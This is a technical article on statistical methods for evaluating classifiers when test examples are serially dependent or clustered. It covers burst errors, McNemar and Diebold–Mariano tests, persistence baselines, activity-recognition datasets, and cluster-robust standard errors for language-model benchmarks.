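The alternative is to assume a variance inflation factor (VIF) and replace n with the effective sample size, which gives a limit of 3 × VIF/n. The two limits are the same if all bursts have the same length. If lengths vary, the VIF limit is higher, because long bursts add more to the variance than to the average length, L. In a Markov chain with rare errors, the VIF is about 2L − 1. The table shows the results for 600 windows without errors.

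| Average burst length, L | Inflation factor | Upper limit from L | Upper limit from the factor | Chance of no errors if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.25% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 9 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 19 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 74% |

The last column shows how badly the ordinary rule fails. If bursts average five errors and the true error rate is just above 0.5%, more than half of all tests will be error-free, and each of those will give a limit below the true error rate, which should happen in only 5% of tests under the rule.

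An evaluator who can justify assuming m-dependence can bound the error rate without knowing the burst length. If windows more than three places apart are independent, taking every fourth window gives 150 independent examples. The classifier labels all of them correctly, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/150 = 2% on the error rate. This limit holds however errors cluster within the three-window range, but it fails if dependence extends further.

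Otherwise, the average burst length L or the inflation factor has to come from outside the test, for example from an earlier recording on which the same classifier made errors. Evaluators need to report the assumed value and its source with the limit, because an error-free test can't be used to check the value and doubling L doubles the limit. For example, they could report that the classifier made no errors in 600 windows, and that the upper limit for its error rate is 2.5% if bursts average five windows, as in an earlier recording, and 5% if they average ten.

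## How is a classifier tested against chance or against another classifier on the same sequence?

When two classifiers label the same sequence, an evaluator can subtract one classifier's correctness indicators from the other's and apply the variance estimates for accuracy to the resulting series of differences. A test against chance needs more care, because a classifier that has learned nothing can still have long runs of correct answers if its outputs and the true labels both change slowly.

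### The paired difference

Let Aₜ and Bₜ be the correctness indicators of classifiers A and B on example t. Their difference

Dₜ = Aₜ − Bₜ

is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. Its average, D̄, is the difference in accuracy, with variance

Var(D̄) = Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B)

Comparing the two classifiers' separate intervals ignores the covariance between their accuracy estimates, which is usually positive because the same examples tend to be hard for both.

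Suppose A gets 9,000 of 10,000 examples right and B gets 8,900. Only A is right on 300 examples, and only B is right on 200. Then D̄ is 0.01, and the variance of a single Dₜ is 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be √(0.0499/10,000) = 0.0022. Adding the two separate binomial variances would give a standard error of 0.0043, almost twice as large.

For a dependent sequence, the evaluator replaces 0.0499 with the long-run variance of D, estimated with a HAC estimator or from blocks. The 95% interval is still D̄ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

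### McNemar's test and runs of wins

The standard test for this comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the examples on which exactly one classifier is right. If only A is right on f of them and only B on b, the statistic is

(f − b)²/(f + b)

Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) compares McNemar's statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. In the example above, the statistic is 100²/500 = 20.

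An exact version of the test is better when there are few disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 20 made-up test problems. A repair method called DRAGO is right on 8 problems where plain prompting fails, and wrong on 1 where plain prompting succeeds. The two agree on the other 11. If they were equally accurate, each of the 9 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either method, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would have probability 2 × 10/512 = 0.039.

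This calculation treats the 9 disagreements as independent coin tosses, which is wrong if one cause determines the outcome on several neighbouring examples. 1Cademy's *Disadvantage of McNemar's test* (2022), a short teaching note, gives the example of continuous speech recognition, where an error on one word depends heavily on errors on the words around it.

McNemar's statistic, nD̄² divided by the average of Dₜ², uses the variance that D̄ would have under independence. If D has a variance inflation factor of 4, the statistic is four times too large, and the nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis of equal accuracy 33% of the time. Dividing the statistic by the inflation factor corrects this. In the example, a factor of 4 would reduce the statistic from 20 to 5, which is still significant, while a factor of 9 would reduce it to 2.2, which is not.

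McNemar's test can remain valid even when the two classifiers' disagreements cluster. If both classifiers are guessing during a dark stretch of video, they will disagree often there, but each is equally likely to be correct in any one disagreement, regardless of which was correct in the last. The differences in their correctness are then uncorrelated. The test fails when the same classifier tends to be correct in several neighbouring disagreements.

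### Hard stretches can cancel

In the earlier video, slowly changing light moves a classifier's accuracy between 0.95 and 0.85, and the inflation factor is 6.5. If a second classifier responds to the light in exactly the same way, and the two make independent errors given the light, the effect of the light cancels in every Dₜ and the inflation factor for the difference is 1.

Cancellation depends on how the classifiers respond. The table compares three cases, each with 10,000 frames and a true accuracy of 90% for both classifiers.

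| Effect of the light | Factor, A | Factor, B | Factor, difference | 95% margin for the difference (percentage points) | False rejections by McNemar's 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do better in good light | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 | ±0.8 | 5% |
| Only B does better in good light | 1 | 6.5 | 3.75 | ±1.6 | 31% |
| A does better in good light, B in poor light | 6.5 | 6.5 | 11.7 | ±2.9 | 57% |

Combining the two classifiers' standard errors, each corrected for autocorrelation, would give ±2.1 points in both the first and the last case, which is far too wide in the first and too narrow in the last. The autocorrelation of the difference in accuracy cannot be calculated from the autocorrelations of the two accuracies alone.

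### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have the same problem when they compare two forecasts of the same series. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test that allows forecast errors to be correlated over time and between the two forecasts. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how bad each error is, and takes the difference between the two losses at every time. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this difference is Dₜ with its sign reversed. The statistic is

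DM = √n × D̄/√V

where V is the estimated long-run variance of D. In a long test, it is approximately standard normal if the two classifiers are equally accurate.

For forecasts made h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano estimate V by giving full weight to the autocovariances up to lag h − 1. They chose this limit because the errors of optimal forecasts are at most (h − 1)-dependent. For a classifier tested on overlapping windows, m replaces h − 1, so h is 4 in the earlier case of 75% overlap, where m = 3.

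The test rejects too often in short series. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiply DM by

√( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n )

and compare the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier corrects an approximate bias in V. For h = 1 it is √((n − 1)/n), the familiar change from dividing by n to dividing by n − 1 in a sample variance.

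To see the effect, suppose that the 20 outcomes in the DRAGO example came from consecutive overlapping windows, in this order:

0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 −1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0

The average is 0.35. The autocovariances at lags 0 to 3 are 0.328, 0.171, 0.065 and −0.023, so

V = 0.328 + 2 × (0.171 + 0.065 − 0.023) = 0.754

DM = √20 × 0.35/√0.754 = 1.80

The multiplier is √(13.6/20) = 0.825, and the corrected statistic is 1.49. The critical value with 19 degrees of freedom is 2.09, and the p-value is about 0.15 instead of McNemar's 0.039. The eight wins came in only two runs, which is much weaker evidence than eight separate wins. (Twenty windows are too few for a reliable test of either kind. With 10,000 windows, the multiplier would be 0.9997.)

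Full weights can make V negative. In simulations with h = 6, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017, *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*) found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 observations and over 40% with 8, but rarely with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative V as zero, which automatically rejects equal accuracy in a two-sided test and so produces many false rejections. Bartlett weights avoid negative estimates, but in the simulations a variance estimator that measures the strength of slow waves in the data, as the cosine-wave method does, gave the best results for forecasts several steps ahead.

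Even when V is positive, the Diebold–Mariano test is unreliable if the loss difference is strongly autocorrelated. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test loses power as the autocorrelation grows, and that beyond a certain point it has no power and rejects true null hypotheses.

A changing difference instead makes false rejections rarer. In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu consider forecasts that are equally accurate on average although the mean difference varies over time. In long series of such forecasts, the test almost never rejects. A plausible reason is that V includes the changes in the mean as noise.

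### Why a useless classifier can seem better than chance

For two equally common classes, the chance level of accuracy is 0.5. Let the true labels Yₜ and the predictions Xₜ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The product XₜYₜ is +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so

Cₜ = (1 + XₜYₜ)/2

The correctness indicator therefore has the same autocorrelations as the product.

Suppose the classifier has no skill, meaning that the series of predictions is independent of the series of labels, and that both classes are equally common in each series. The product then has mean 0 and variance 1. Its lag-h autocorrelation is

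E[XₜYₜ Xₜ₊ₕYₜ₊ₕ] = E[XₜXₜ₊ₕ] × E[YₜYₜ₊ₕ] = ρ_X(h) × ρ_Y(h)

**The autocorrelation of correctness is the product of the autocorrelations of the predictions and the labels.** If each is 0.9ʰ at lag h, the autocorrelation of correctness is 0.81ʰ, and the variance inflation factor is 1.81/0.19 = 9.5. If either series is independent over time, the product is zero at every nonzero lag and the factor is 1, however persistent the other series is.

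With a variance inflation factor of 9.5, a test set of 10,000 examples has an effective sample size of about 1,050. The accuracy of a classifier no better than chance would usually fall within 3 percentage points of 50%, compared with 1 point if its errors were independent. A significance test that ignored the dependence would give a significant result, above or below chance, 53% of the time.

Bartlett's correction for two unrelated autocorrelated series has the same form, because accuracy is a linear function of correlation when both series are balanced. The average of XₜYₜ is then the correlation r between predictions and labels, so accuracy equals (1 + r)/2, and testing accuracy against 0.5 is the same as testing whether r is zero.

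The factor of 9.5 applies to testing the no-skill hypothesis, not to an interval for the accuracy of a good classifier, whose errors may be nearly independent even if the labels are persistent. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) gives one such case, a classifier that is equally likely to be wrong on either class. Independence also requires that an error depend only on the current label. If the classifier were wrong on 5% of one class and 15% of the other, the label would affect correctness as the light does in the video, but the autocorrelation of correctness would be at most 0.028.

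If correct and incorrect answers follow a two-state Markov chain, an evaluator can test accuracy against any fixed value without looking at the two series separately. *A Binomial Distribution With Dependent Trials* (Xekalaki and Panaretos, 2004) describes such a test for judging how often a model's prediction intervals contain the outcome. For a chance level of 0.5, the paper's variance formula gives an inflation factor of λ/(1 − λ), where λ is now the probability that a correct answer follows a correct answer. In the example above, λ is 0.905, so the factor is again 9.5.

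### Unequal classes and the Pesaran–Timmermann test

The product rule for accuracy fails if the predictions are unbalanced, whether or not the labels are balanced. Suppose the labels are balanced with autocorrelations of 0.9ʰ, and a classifier picks the first class at random 75% of the time. Its predictions are independent over time, but the inflation factor for its accuracy is 5.5. This is because its accuracy depends partly on the first class's share of the test labels, and slowly changing labels make that share vary more from test to test. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, the factor is 19.

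Pesaran and Timmermann (2009), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multicategory Variables*, developed tests for serially dependent categories that avoid this problem. In the 2006 working paper version, Pesaran and Timmermann first calculate the accuracy expected by chance from the observed class shares. If the classifier assigns a share x̄ of the examples to the first class and the true share is ȳ, this is

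P* = x̄ȳ + (1 − x̄)(1 − ȳ)

For x̄ = 0.75 and ȳ = 0.6, for example, P* is 0.55. With xₜ and yₜ equal to 1 for the first class and 0 for the other, the excess over chance is exactly twice a covariance:

p̂ − P* = 2 × [ average of (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) ]

Subtracting the two means removes the effect of unequal classes, so the product rule holds again for the terms of this average. An evaluator can estimate the long-run variance of these terms and test whether the excess is zero. Pesaran and Timmermann do the equivalent by regressing yₜ on xₜ with Newey–West standard errors.

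They also propose adding the previous label and the previous prediction to the regression. The regression then measures only the information in the prediction for example t that these earlier values do not contain. For more than two categories, they replace the single correlation with canonical correlations, which are the largest correlations obtainable by assigning numbers to the categories.

One simulation study cut unrelated autoregressive series into two, three or four equally likely categories. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, tests that ignored serial dependence commonly rejected independence 20–30% of the time instead of 5%. For two categories, the rate was close to 25%. If both series have this autocorrelation, the product rule gives an inflation factor of about 2.7 and a false rejection rate of 23%, which agrees well with the simulated rate.

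Correcting only the standard errors left false rejection rates of 10–15% in the smaller samples. Also adding earlier values to the regression brought the rate close to 5%, except with 20 observations, where it was nearer 10%.

The correction changed the conclusion in a real example that compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with the outcomes from 1992 to 2005. The ordinary tests gave strong evidence that the current-year forecasts predicted the growth category, but the corrected statistics generally fell short of the 5% critical value. The sample had only 54 quarters of persistent data, so this result does not show that the forecasts were useless.

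### Evidence from conversations with language models

Schessl studied the same problem in 202 conversations, using correlations between text measures and labels instead of classifier accuracy. The conversations contained 11,639 pairs of a user message and a model reply. A language model judged whether each reply was manipulative and assigned two other labels. A pooled test treats all the pairs as independent.

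Schessl's worked example shows why the correction should use the autocorrelation of both series. A measure with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label over 200 turns, and the pooled p-value is 0.034. If the label's autocorrelation is 0.33, Bartlett's formula gives an effective sample size of about 116 and a p-value of 0.11. Using only the measure's autocorrelation would overcorrect, giving an effective sample size of 22 and a p-value of 0.50.

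Simulations with the same conversation lengths also followed the product rule. When either series was independent over time, the pooled test rejected a true hypothesis of no association in 4.7% to 5.7% of cases. The rate rose to 70.6% when the lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.95 for the measure and 0.97 for the label. The real labels had much lower median autocorrelations of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16. With a label autocorrelation of 0.35, the highest rejection rate was 20.1%.

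Bartlett's formula alone still gave false rejection rates of up to 52%. One reason is that autocorrelations estimated within short conversations are too low. The estimates averaged 0.78 when the true value was 0.95. Resampling whole conversations kept the false rejection rate between 4.7% and 6.3%.

In the real data, 65 of 113 associations were significant in the pooled analysis after adjustment for multiple tests. When Schessl also required significance under both Bartlett's formula and the conversation bootstrap, 35 remained, 46.2% fewer.

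This loss reflects more than serial correlation. It came entirely from the bootstrap, which also allows for lasting differences between conversations; Bartlett's formula by itself kept all 65 associations. For example, one measure's correlation with the manipulation label was 0.186 across all turns but fell to 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages.

Some of the 30 lost associations may be real, because the corrected test has less power, but the correction seems to have removed many weak findings. Schessl split the data in two and repeated the analysis with a stricter version of the criterion. Of the 35 associations that passed in the first part, 10 replicated in 36 unseen conversations, compared with 2 of the 21 that only the pooled test had supported.

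Only four users supplied the conversations, and one of them contributed 79.1% of the pairs. Under the stricter criterion, leaving out one user at a time gave losses between 43.3% and 67.5%. On three public collections of human conversations, the losses were 0%, 0% and 5.3%. The labels in those collections had average autocorrelations near or below zero, so the product rule predicts little harm from serial dependence. The 46.2% loss therefore comes from one unusual dataset and does not estimate the loss in conversation studies generally.

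Schessl shows that randomly shuffling labels is a poor way to simulate chance because it destroys their autocorrelation. Within individual conversations, 1,231 correlations were nominally significant. Shuffled labels produced about 510 on average, which put the excess over chance at 142%. When Schessl instead rotated each label series, moving it along the conversation and wrapping the end round to the start, the average was 1,004 and the excess fell to 23%. An evaluator who uses a permutation test for a classifier can rotate the labels in the same way.

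### Repeating the last label

Persistent labels also make it easy to beat chance without looking at the input. A program that repeats the previous true label is right whenever the label has not changed. For two balanced classes with a lag-1 autocorrelation of ρ, its accuracy is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 95% for ρ = 0.9. A classifier with 90% accuracy would be far above chance but less accurate than this program.

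Žliobaitė and colleagues call a classifier that always repeats the last label the persistent classifier. Their main example is the Electricity dataset, in which classifiers predict every half hour whether the New South Wales electricity price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Always choosing the more common class gives 58% accuracy, but the persistent classifier gives 85.3%. Only 6 of the 18 published results they collected for new classifiers were higher than 85.3%.

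Repeating the last label is not always the stronger baseline. It beats the majority class only if the probability that two neighbouring labels match is greater than the majority class's share. In a dataset of days with high and normal ozone levels, 97% of the days are normal, while neighbouring labels match 95% of the time. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend comparing a classifier with both baselines. They also propose a score,

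(p̂ − p_per)/(1 − p_per)

where p_per is the accuracy of repeating the last label. The score is the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier eliminates. For the Electricity data, an accuracy of 88.5% scores 0.22 and an accuracy of 80.8% scores −0.31.

An observed lead over this baseline still needs an interval. Six results on the Electricity data beat the baseline, the lowest at 85.7%, a lead of 0.4 points. An evaluator cannot tell from the two accuracies alone whether that lead could be due to chance. The baseline's correctness indicators are 0 when the label changes and 1 otherwise, so the evaluator can subtract them from the classifier's indicators and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the paired differences.

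Comparing a classifier with a baseline that repeats the previous label is fair only if the classifier could also have had access to that label. In the data streams that Žliobaitė and colleagues study, the true label arrives before the next prediction is due. A wristband that recognises activities usually never receives the true labels, so a program that repeats them could not replace it. The relevant baseline for the wristband is always predicting the majority class, and the persistence of the labels matters only when calculating the standard error.

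## Is time, the recording or the person the right unit when there are many recordings?

A test of a wearable-sensor classifier usually contains many recordings from several people. Accuracy varies within a recording, between recordings and between people. The evaluator has to decide what the accuracy estimate should describe before choosing a variance formula, because a confidence interval should include only the variation that would occur if someone repeated the test for that target.

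### Three targets, three weightings

Shi and colleagues weight every window equally to estimate accuracy on the test recordings, every recording equally to estimate accuracy on new recordings from the same people, and every person equally to estimate accuracy on new people.

The three averages can differ widely. Suppose one person supplies a single recording of 800 windows, and the classifier is right on 95% of them. Another person supplies three short recordings of 100, 50 and 50 windows, with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. The classifier gets 905 of the 1,000 windows right, or 90.5%. The average over the four recordings is 76.3%, and the average over the two people, whose accuracies are 95% and 72.5%, is 83.8%.

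Accuracy on the test recordings means accuracy under the conditions of those recordings. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which moments occurred in them.

### Why a correction within recordings is not enough

Suppose a test has I people, R recordings and N windows, divided evenly. True accuracy varies between people with variance σ²ₚ and between recordings of the same person with variance σ²ᵣ, and V is the long-run variance within a recording. If the target is accuracy on new people, the variance of measured accuracy is

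Var(p̂) = σ²ₚ/I + σ²ᵣ/R + V/N

For new recordings from the same people, the term σ²ₚ/I drops out because every repetition would use the same people. For the recordings in the test, only V/N remains.

A test set with 25 people, four recordings per person and 100 windows per recording has 10,000 windows. If the standard deviations σₚ and σᵣ are both 5 percentage points and V is 0.8, close to its value in the running example, the three terms are 0.0001, 0.000025 and 0.00008. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points for the recordings in the test, 1.0 for new recordings and 1.4 for new people.

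A HAC interval estimates only V/N, so it would contain the accuracy on new people 78% of the time. If the recordings were longer and each had ten times as many windows, V/N would shrink to a tenth but the other two terms would stay the same, so coverage would fall to 37%.

The HAC estimate measures deviations from each recording's own average, so it misses the other terms, just as it misses the effect of a camera mount on a whole recording. Using the overall average instead would help very little, because a lasting difference between people produces the same autocovariance at every lag, but with K = 11 the Bartlett weights would capture only about 3% of σ²ₚ/I in this example.

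### The variance for each target

For the recordings in the test, Shi and colleagues add up the Bartlett sums of all recordings:

Var = c/N² × Σ [ Σ uₜ² + 2 Σ (1 − h/(K + 1)) Σ uₜuₜ₊ₕ ]

The outer sum runs over recordings, so each product combines windows from the same recording, and uₜ is the deviation from that recording's average. The factor c = N/(N − R) corrects for estimating the R averages. K is the larger of ⌊4(T/100)^(2/9)⌋, where T is the average number of windows per recording, and twice the largest lag at which windows share readings. With 75% overlap, windows share readings up to lag 3, so K is at least 6. The critical value is 1.96.

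For new recordings, let A be the accuracy on one recording and Ā the average over all recordings. The variance is

Var = I/(I − 1) × (1/R²) × Σ [ Σ (A − Ā) ]²

where the inner sum runs over one person's recordings and the outer sum over people. The critical value comes from the t distribution with I − 1 degrees of freedom.

This formula includes more than its target requires. Adding up a person's deviations before squaring them brings in the differences between people, which would not change if the same people made new recordings. The interval is therefore too wide for exactly the same people, and it suits new recordings from new people better. If one person's recordings are independent of each other given that person, a variance for the same people is

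Var = (1/R²) × Σ Rᵢsᵢ²

where Rᵢ is the number of recordings from person i and sᵢ² is the variance of their accuracies around that person's own average. This requires at least two recordings from everyone.

For new people, the evaluator needs only one number per person. If s² is the variance of the I personal accuracies, then

Var = s²/I

again with I − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the batch means formula with people as blocks. A person's measured accuracy varies with the person, the recordings and the moments, so s²/I estimates all three terms of the variance at once, without a bandwidth.

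### Simulated tests

Shi and colleagues checked these methods in their simulations of two classifiers, each right on 80% of windows. Each simulated person had two recordings of equal length, and each window held 64 readings. Some settings added longer-lasting serial dependence or persistent differences between people and between recordings. The table gives the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests, from 1,000 to 2,000 test sets per setting.

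| Target | Overlap | Independent windows | HAC within recordings | Person averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the test | 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% | |
| Recordings in the test | 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% | |
| Recordings in the test | 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% | |
| New people | | 72.4% | 66.2% | 5.5% |

The HAC correction removes most of the excess for the recordings in the test but almost none of it for new people. If the measured difference is roughly normal, a rate of 72.4% implies a true variance about 31 times the variance under independence, and a rate of 66.2% implies a true variance still about 20 times the HAC estimate.

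The Bartlett weights probably account for much of the remaining excess at 75% overlap. With K = 6, they multiply the autocorrelations at lags 1, 2 and 3 by 0.86, 0.71 and 0.57. If those autocorrelations decrease linearly with lag and are just large enough to produce the 16.9%, the expected rate after the correction is 6.6%.

The final HAC calculation reused random seeds from earlier simulations, and Shi and colleagues could not show that they had chosen the bandwidth rule independently of the data used to test it. They therefore fixed all rules and repeated the comparison on 1,000 new test sets per setting, generated with new seeds. The HAC rates were 5.5%, 6.4% and 7.9% for the three overlaps, and the rates for new people were 73.2%, 66.3% and 4.6%. The 7.9% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the miscalibration at dense overlap is real, though small.

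The person-level test is valid but has low power. When one classifier was 2 points better, the person-level test detected the difference in 14.1% of the simulated tests, while the HAC test for the recordings in the test set had a power of 68% to 94% in its own settings. A HAC test would also reject more often than the person-level test in the new-people setting, even when there is no difference.

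### Two activity datasets

The real data were the two collections of accelerometer recordings, WISDM and HARTH. In WISDM, 51 people performed 18 activities while a phone took 20 readings a second. In HARTH, 22 people went about their normal lives wearing a thigh sensor that took 50 readings a second. "New recordings" means something different in each dataset, because a WISDM recording is one uninterrupted bout of a single activity, while a HARTH recording is an uninterrupted stretch that may contain several. Test windows came from 933 recordings in WISDM and up to 409 in HARTH.

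Shi and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with MiniROCKET. MiniROCKET turns each window into a large set of pattern features for a linear classifier. They divided the people into five groups and tested each group with classifiers trained on the other four. The table compares windows that overlap by 75% with windows that do not overlap. Information growth is the HAC variance of the accuracy difference without overlap, divided by its variance with overlap.

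| Data | Growth in windows | Growth in information | Width of 95% interval, independent windows (points) | Width, HAC (points) | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM, 5-second windows | 3.97 | 1.94 | 0.510 | 0.668 | 1.31 |
| WISDM, 10-second windows | 3.93 | 1.87 | 0.743 | 0.906 | 1.22 |
| HARTH, 10-second windows | 3.95 | 1.75 | 0.520 | 0.862 | 1.66 |

Using nearly four times as many windows narrowed the correct interval by 24% to 28%, whereas four times as many independent windows would have halved its width. That is still more than in the idealised overlap calculation, where extra windows gave no gain.

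With non-overlapping windows in WISDM, the HAC interval was narrower than the interval that treats windows as independent, by 8% for 5-second windows and 16% for 10-second windows. Accounting for serial dependence widened the interval by 11% and 3%, respectively, but subtracting each recording's average narrowed it by 17% and 19%. The narrower interval is right for these recordings but would be misleading if applied to any others.

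Changing the target had a much larger effect than correcting for overlap. The next table gives the random forest's score minus MiniROCKET's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for 10-second windows at 75% overlap.

| Data and metric | Recordings in the test | New recordings | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM, accuracy | −9.65 (−10.10 to −9.20) | −9.75 (−12.31 to −7.18) | −9.38 (−11.81 to −6.95) |
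| WISDM, macro-F1 | −8.39 (−8.85 to −7.93) | −8.53 (−11.05 to −6.08) | −8.81 (−11.08 to −6.53) |
| HARTH, accuracy | +0.07 (−0.36 to +0.50) | −2.25 (−5.87 to +1.37) | +0.07 (−4.55 to +4.69) |
| HARTH, macro-F1 | −13.21 (−16.03 to −10.39) | −18.03 (−23.60 to −10.21) | −13.49 (−18.65 to −8.33) |

For accuracy, the interval for new people is about 5 times as wide as the HAC interval in WISDM and 11 times as wide in HARTH. The HARTH interval implies that the difference in accuracy between the classifiers has a standard deviation of about 10 points from person to person. The data rule out a difference of more than half a point on these recordings, but among people in general, either classifier could be 4 points more accurate.

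Equal weights also give a few recordings a lot of influence. In HARTH, 16 of the 409 recordings had eligible windows only if windows could overlap. Leaving them out moves the equal-recording difference from −2.25 to −1.49 points, which implies that MiniROCKET led by about 21 points on average in those 16. The information growth was about 1.75 with or without them.

The numbers come from two similar datasets and two types of classifier, so the ratios could be different in other applications. Twenty-two people is also a small sample for estimating a variance. When the simulated recordings had the same uneven lengths as those in WISDM, the HAC test's false-positive rate at 75% overlap was 8.9% in the original simulations and 6.7% in the new ones. The intervals also treat the predictions as fixed, but the predictions come from five trained versions of each classifier and would change with retraining.

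### Cluster-robust standard errors

The formula for new recordings is an example of a cluster-robust variance. A cluster is a group of examples, such as all windows from one person, that the evaluator treats as independent of other groups. For plain accuracy, with every window counted equally, the variance is

Var = (1/N²) × Σ [ Σ (C − p̂) ]²

The inner sum runs over the examples in a cluster and the outer sum over clusters. Squaring the inner sum gives every pair of examples within a cluster full weight, however far apart they are, and pairs from different clusters no weight. A HAC estimate instead gives pairs less weight the farther apart they are. The clustered estimate needs no bandwidth, but the evaluator has to know where the clusters begin and end.

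Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 windows from each of five people and gets 98, 92, 90, 88 and 82 of them right. Its accuracy is 0.9, and the deviations from that accuracy, summed within each person, are 8, 2, 0, −2 and −8. Their squares add up to 136, so the variance is 136/500² = 0.000544. Multiplying by 5/4, the usual correction for the number of clusters, gives 0.00068. Because the clusters are equally large, this equals s²/I, where s² is the sample variance of the five people's accuracies and I is the number of people. The standard error is 0.026, and with t = 2.776 for 4 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from 0.828 to 0.972. The binomial interval, which treats all 500 windows as independent, would run from 0.874 to 0.926.

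MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain why large clusters need this correction even when correlation is weak. If each cluster has M equally correlated examples, the variance inflation factor is again 1 + (M − 1)ρ. With 400 windows per person, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the variance about fivefold.

When each person has several recordings, test examples can be clustered by recording or by person. Clustering by recording makes the interval too narrow if a person's recordings are correlated, and this problem gets worse as recordings get longer. Clustering by person when recordings are independent leaves fewer clusters, which makes the variance estimate noisier. One rule of thumb is to use the level that gives the larger standard error.

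If everyone walks the same ten routes, people and routes are not nested, and errors may be correlated within a route as well as within a person. An evaluator can then estimate the variance of the accuracy by adding the variance clustered by person to the variance clustered by route and subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of person and route, which the sum counts twice.

### Few clusters and unequal clusters

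Measured accuracy is the average of the clusters' accuracies, so it tends to lie closer to them than the true accuracy does. With few clusters, this makes the estimated variance noticeably too small. In the five-person example, it would be 20% too small on average without the factor of 5/4. The factor removes this bias when clusters are equally large, and the t distribution allows for the remaining noise in the estimate, as does the adjustment in Anglin.

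When clusters differ in size, the cluster-robust variance estimate can be too low, even after the usual correction for the number of clusters. A very large cluster pulls the overall accuracy towards its own, so its deviation from the overall accuracy looks small, even though it contributes most of the true variance. Suppose one of four people supplies 79.1% of the data, as in the conversations that Schessl studied, and the other three supply equal shares. If differences between people are the main source of variation, the variance estimate averages only 12% of the true value, even after it is multiplied by the usual correction of 4/3.

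The jackknife handles this case better if the evaluator leaves out whole clusters instead of blocks and measures the squared differences between the resulting estimates and p̂, instead of between those estimates and their own average. In the four-person example, the jackknife variance is on average within 1% of the true variance, but individual variance estimates are extremely noisy because most of the evidence comes from one person. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this estimator typically gives the most reliable tests, though the tests can be conservative. They also recommend checking results with a wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations.

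Some of the problem remains even with a moderate number of clusters. In simulations by *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026), with 2,000 observations in 50 clusters, the most common test of a regression coefficient often rejected a true hypothesis more than 6% of the time instead of 5%. That error is small, but very uneven cluster sizes are a more serious problem. In *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) derive the condition under which the usual method works in large samples. They report that 77% of empirical articles published in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 violated it.

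### Clustered errors in language-model evaluation

Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model evaluation in 2024. Miller's formula is the cluster-robust variance above without the correction for the number of clusters. Omitting the correction hardly matters for DROP, where the clusters are 588 passages. The formula also works for comparing two models, using the difference between their scores on each question instead of a single model's score.

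DROP was the most extreme of three cases. In RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%. In MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the increase was 88%. The formula 1 + (M − 1)ρ then gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so the 2,500 answers are about as informative as 700 independent ones.

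*evalci* (2026) is a software library for such calculations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) replaces Miller's direct sum with a model in which every cluster has its own random effect. The two methods agree if the correlation is the same in all clusters. If some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the model only approximates it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small, in which case nominal 95% intervals would have a coverage between 57% and 76%.

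Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of having few clusters. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates in GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from templates.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, independent problems | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
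| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

In a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, models repair software from 12 repositories. When Qiu took 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave intervals with 53% coverage. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same tasks and the interval had no width.

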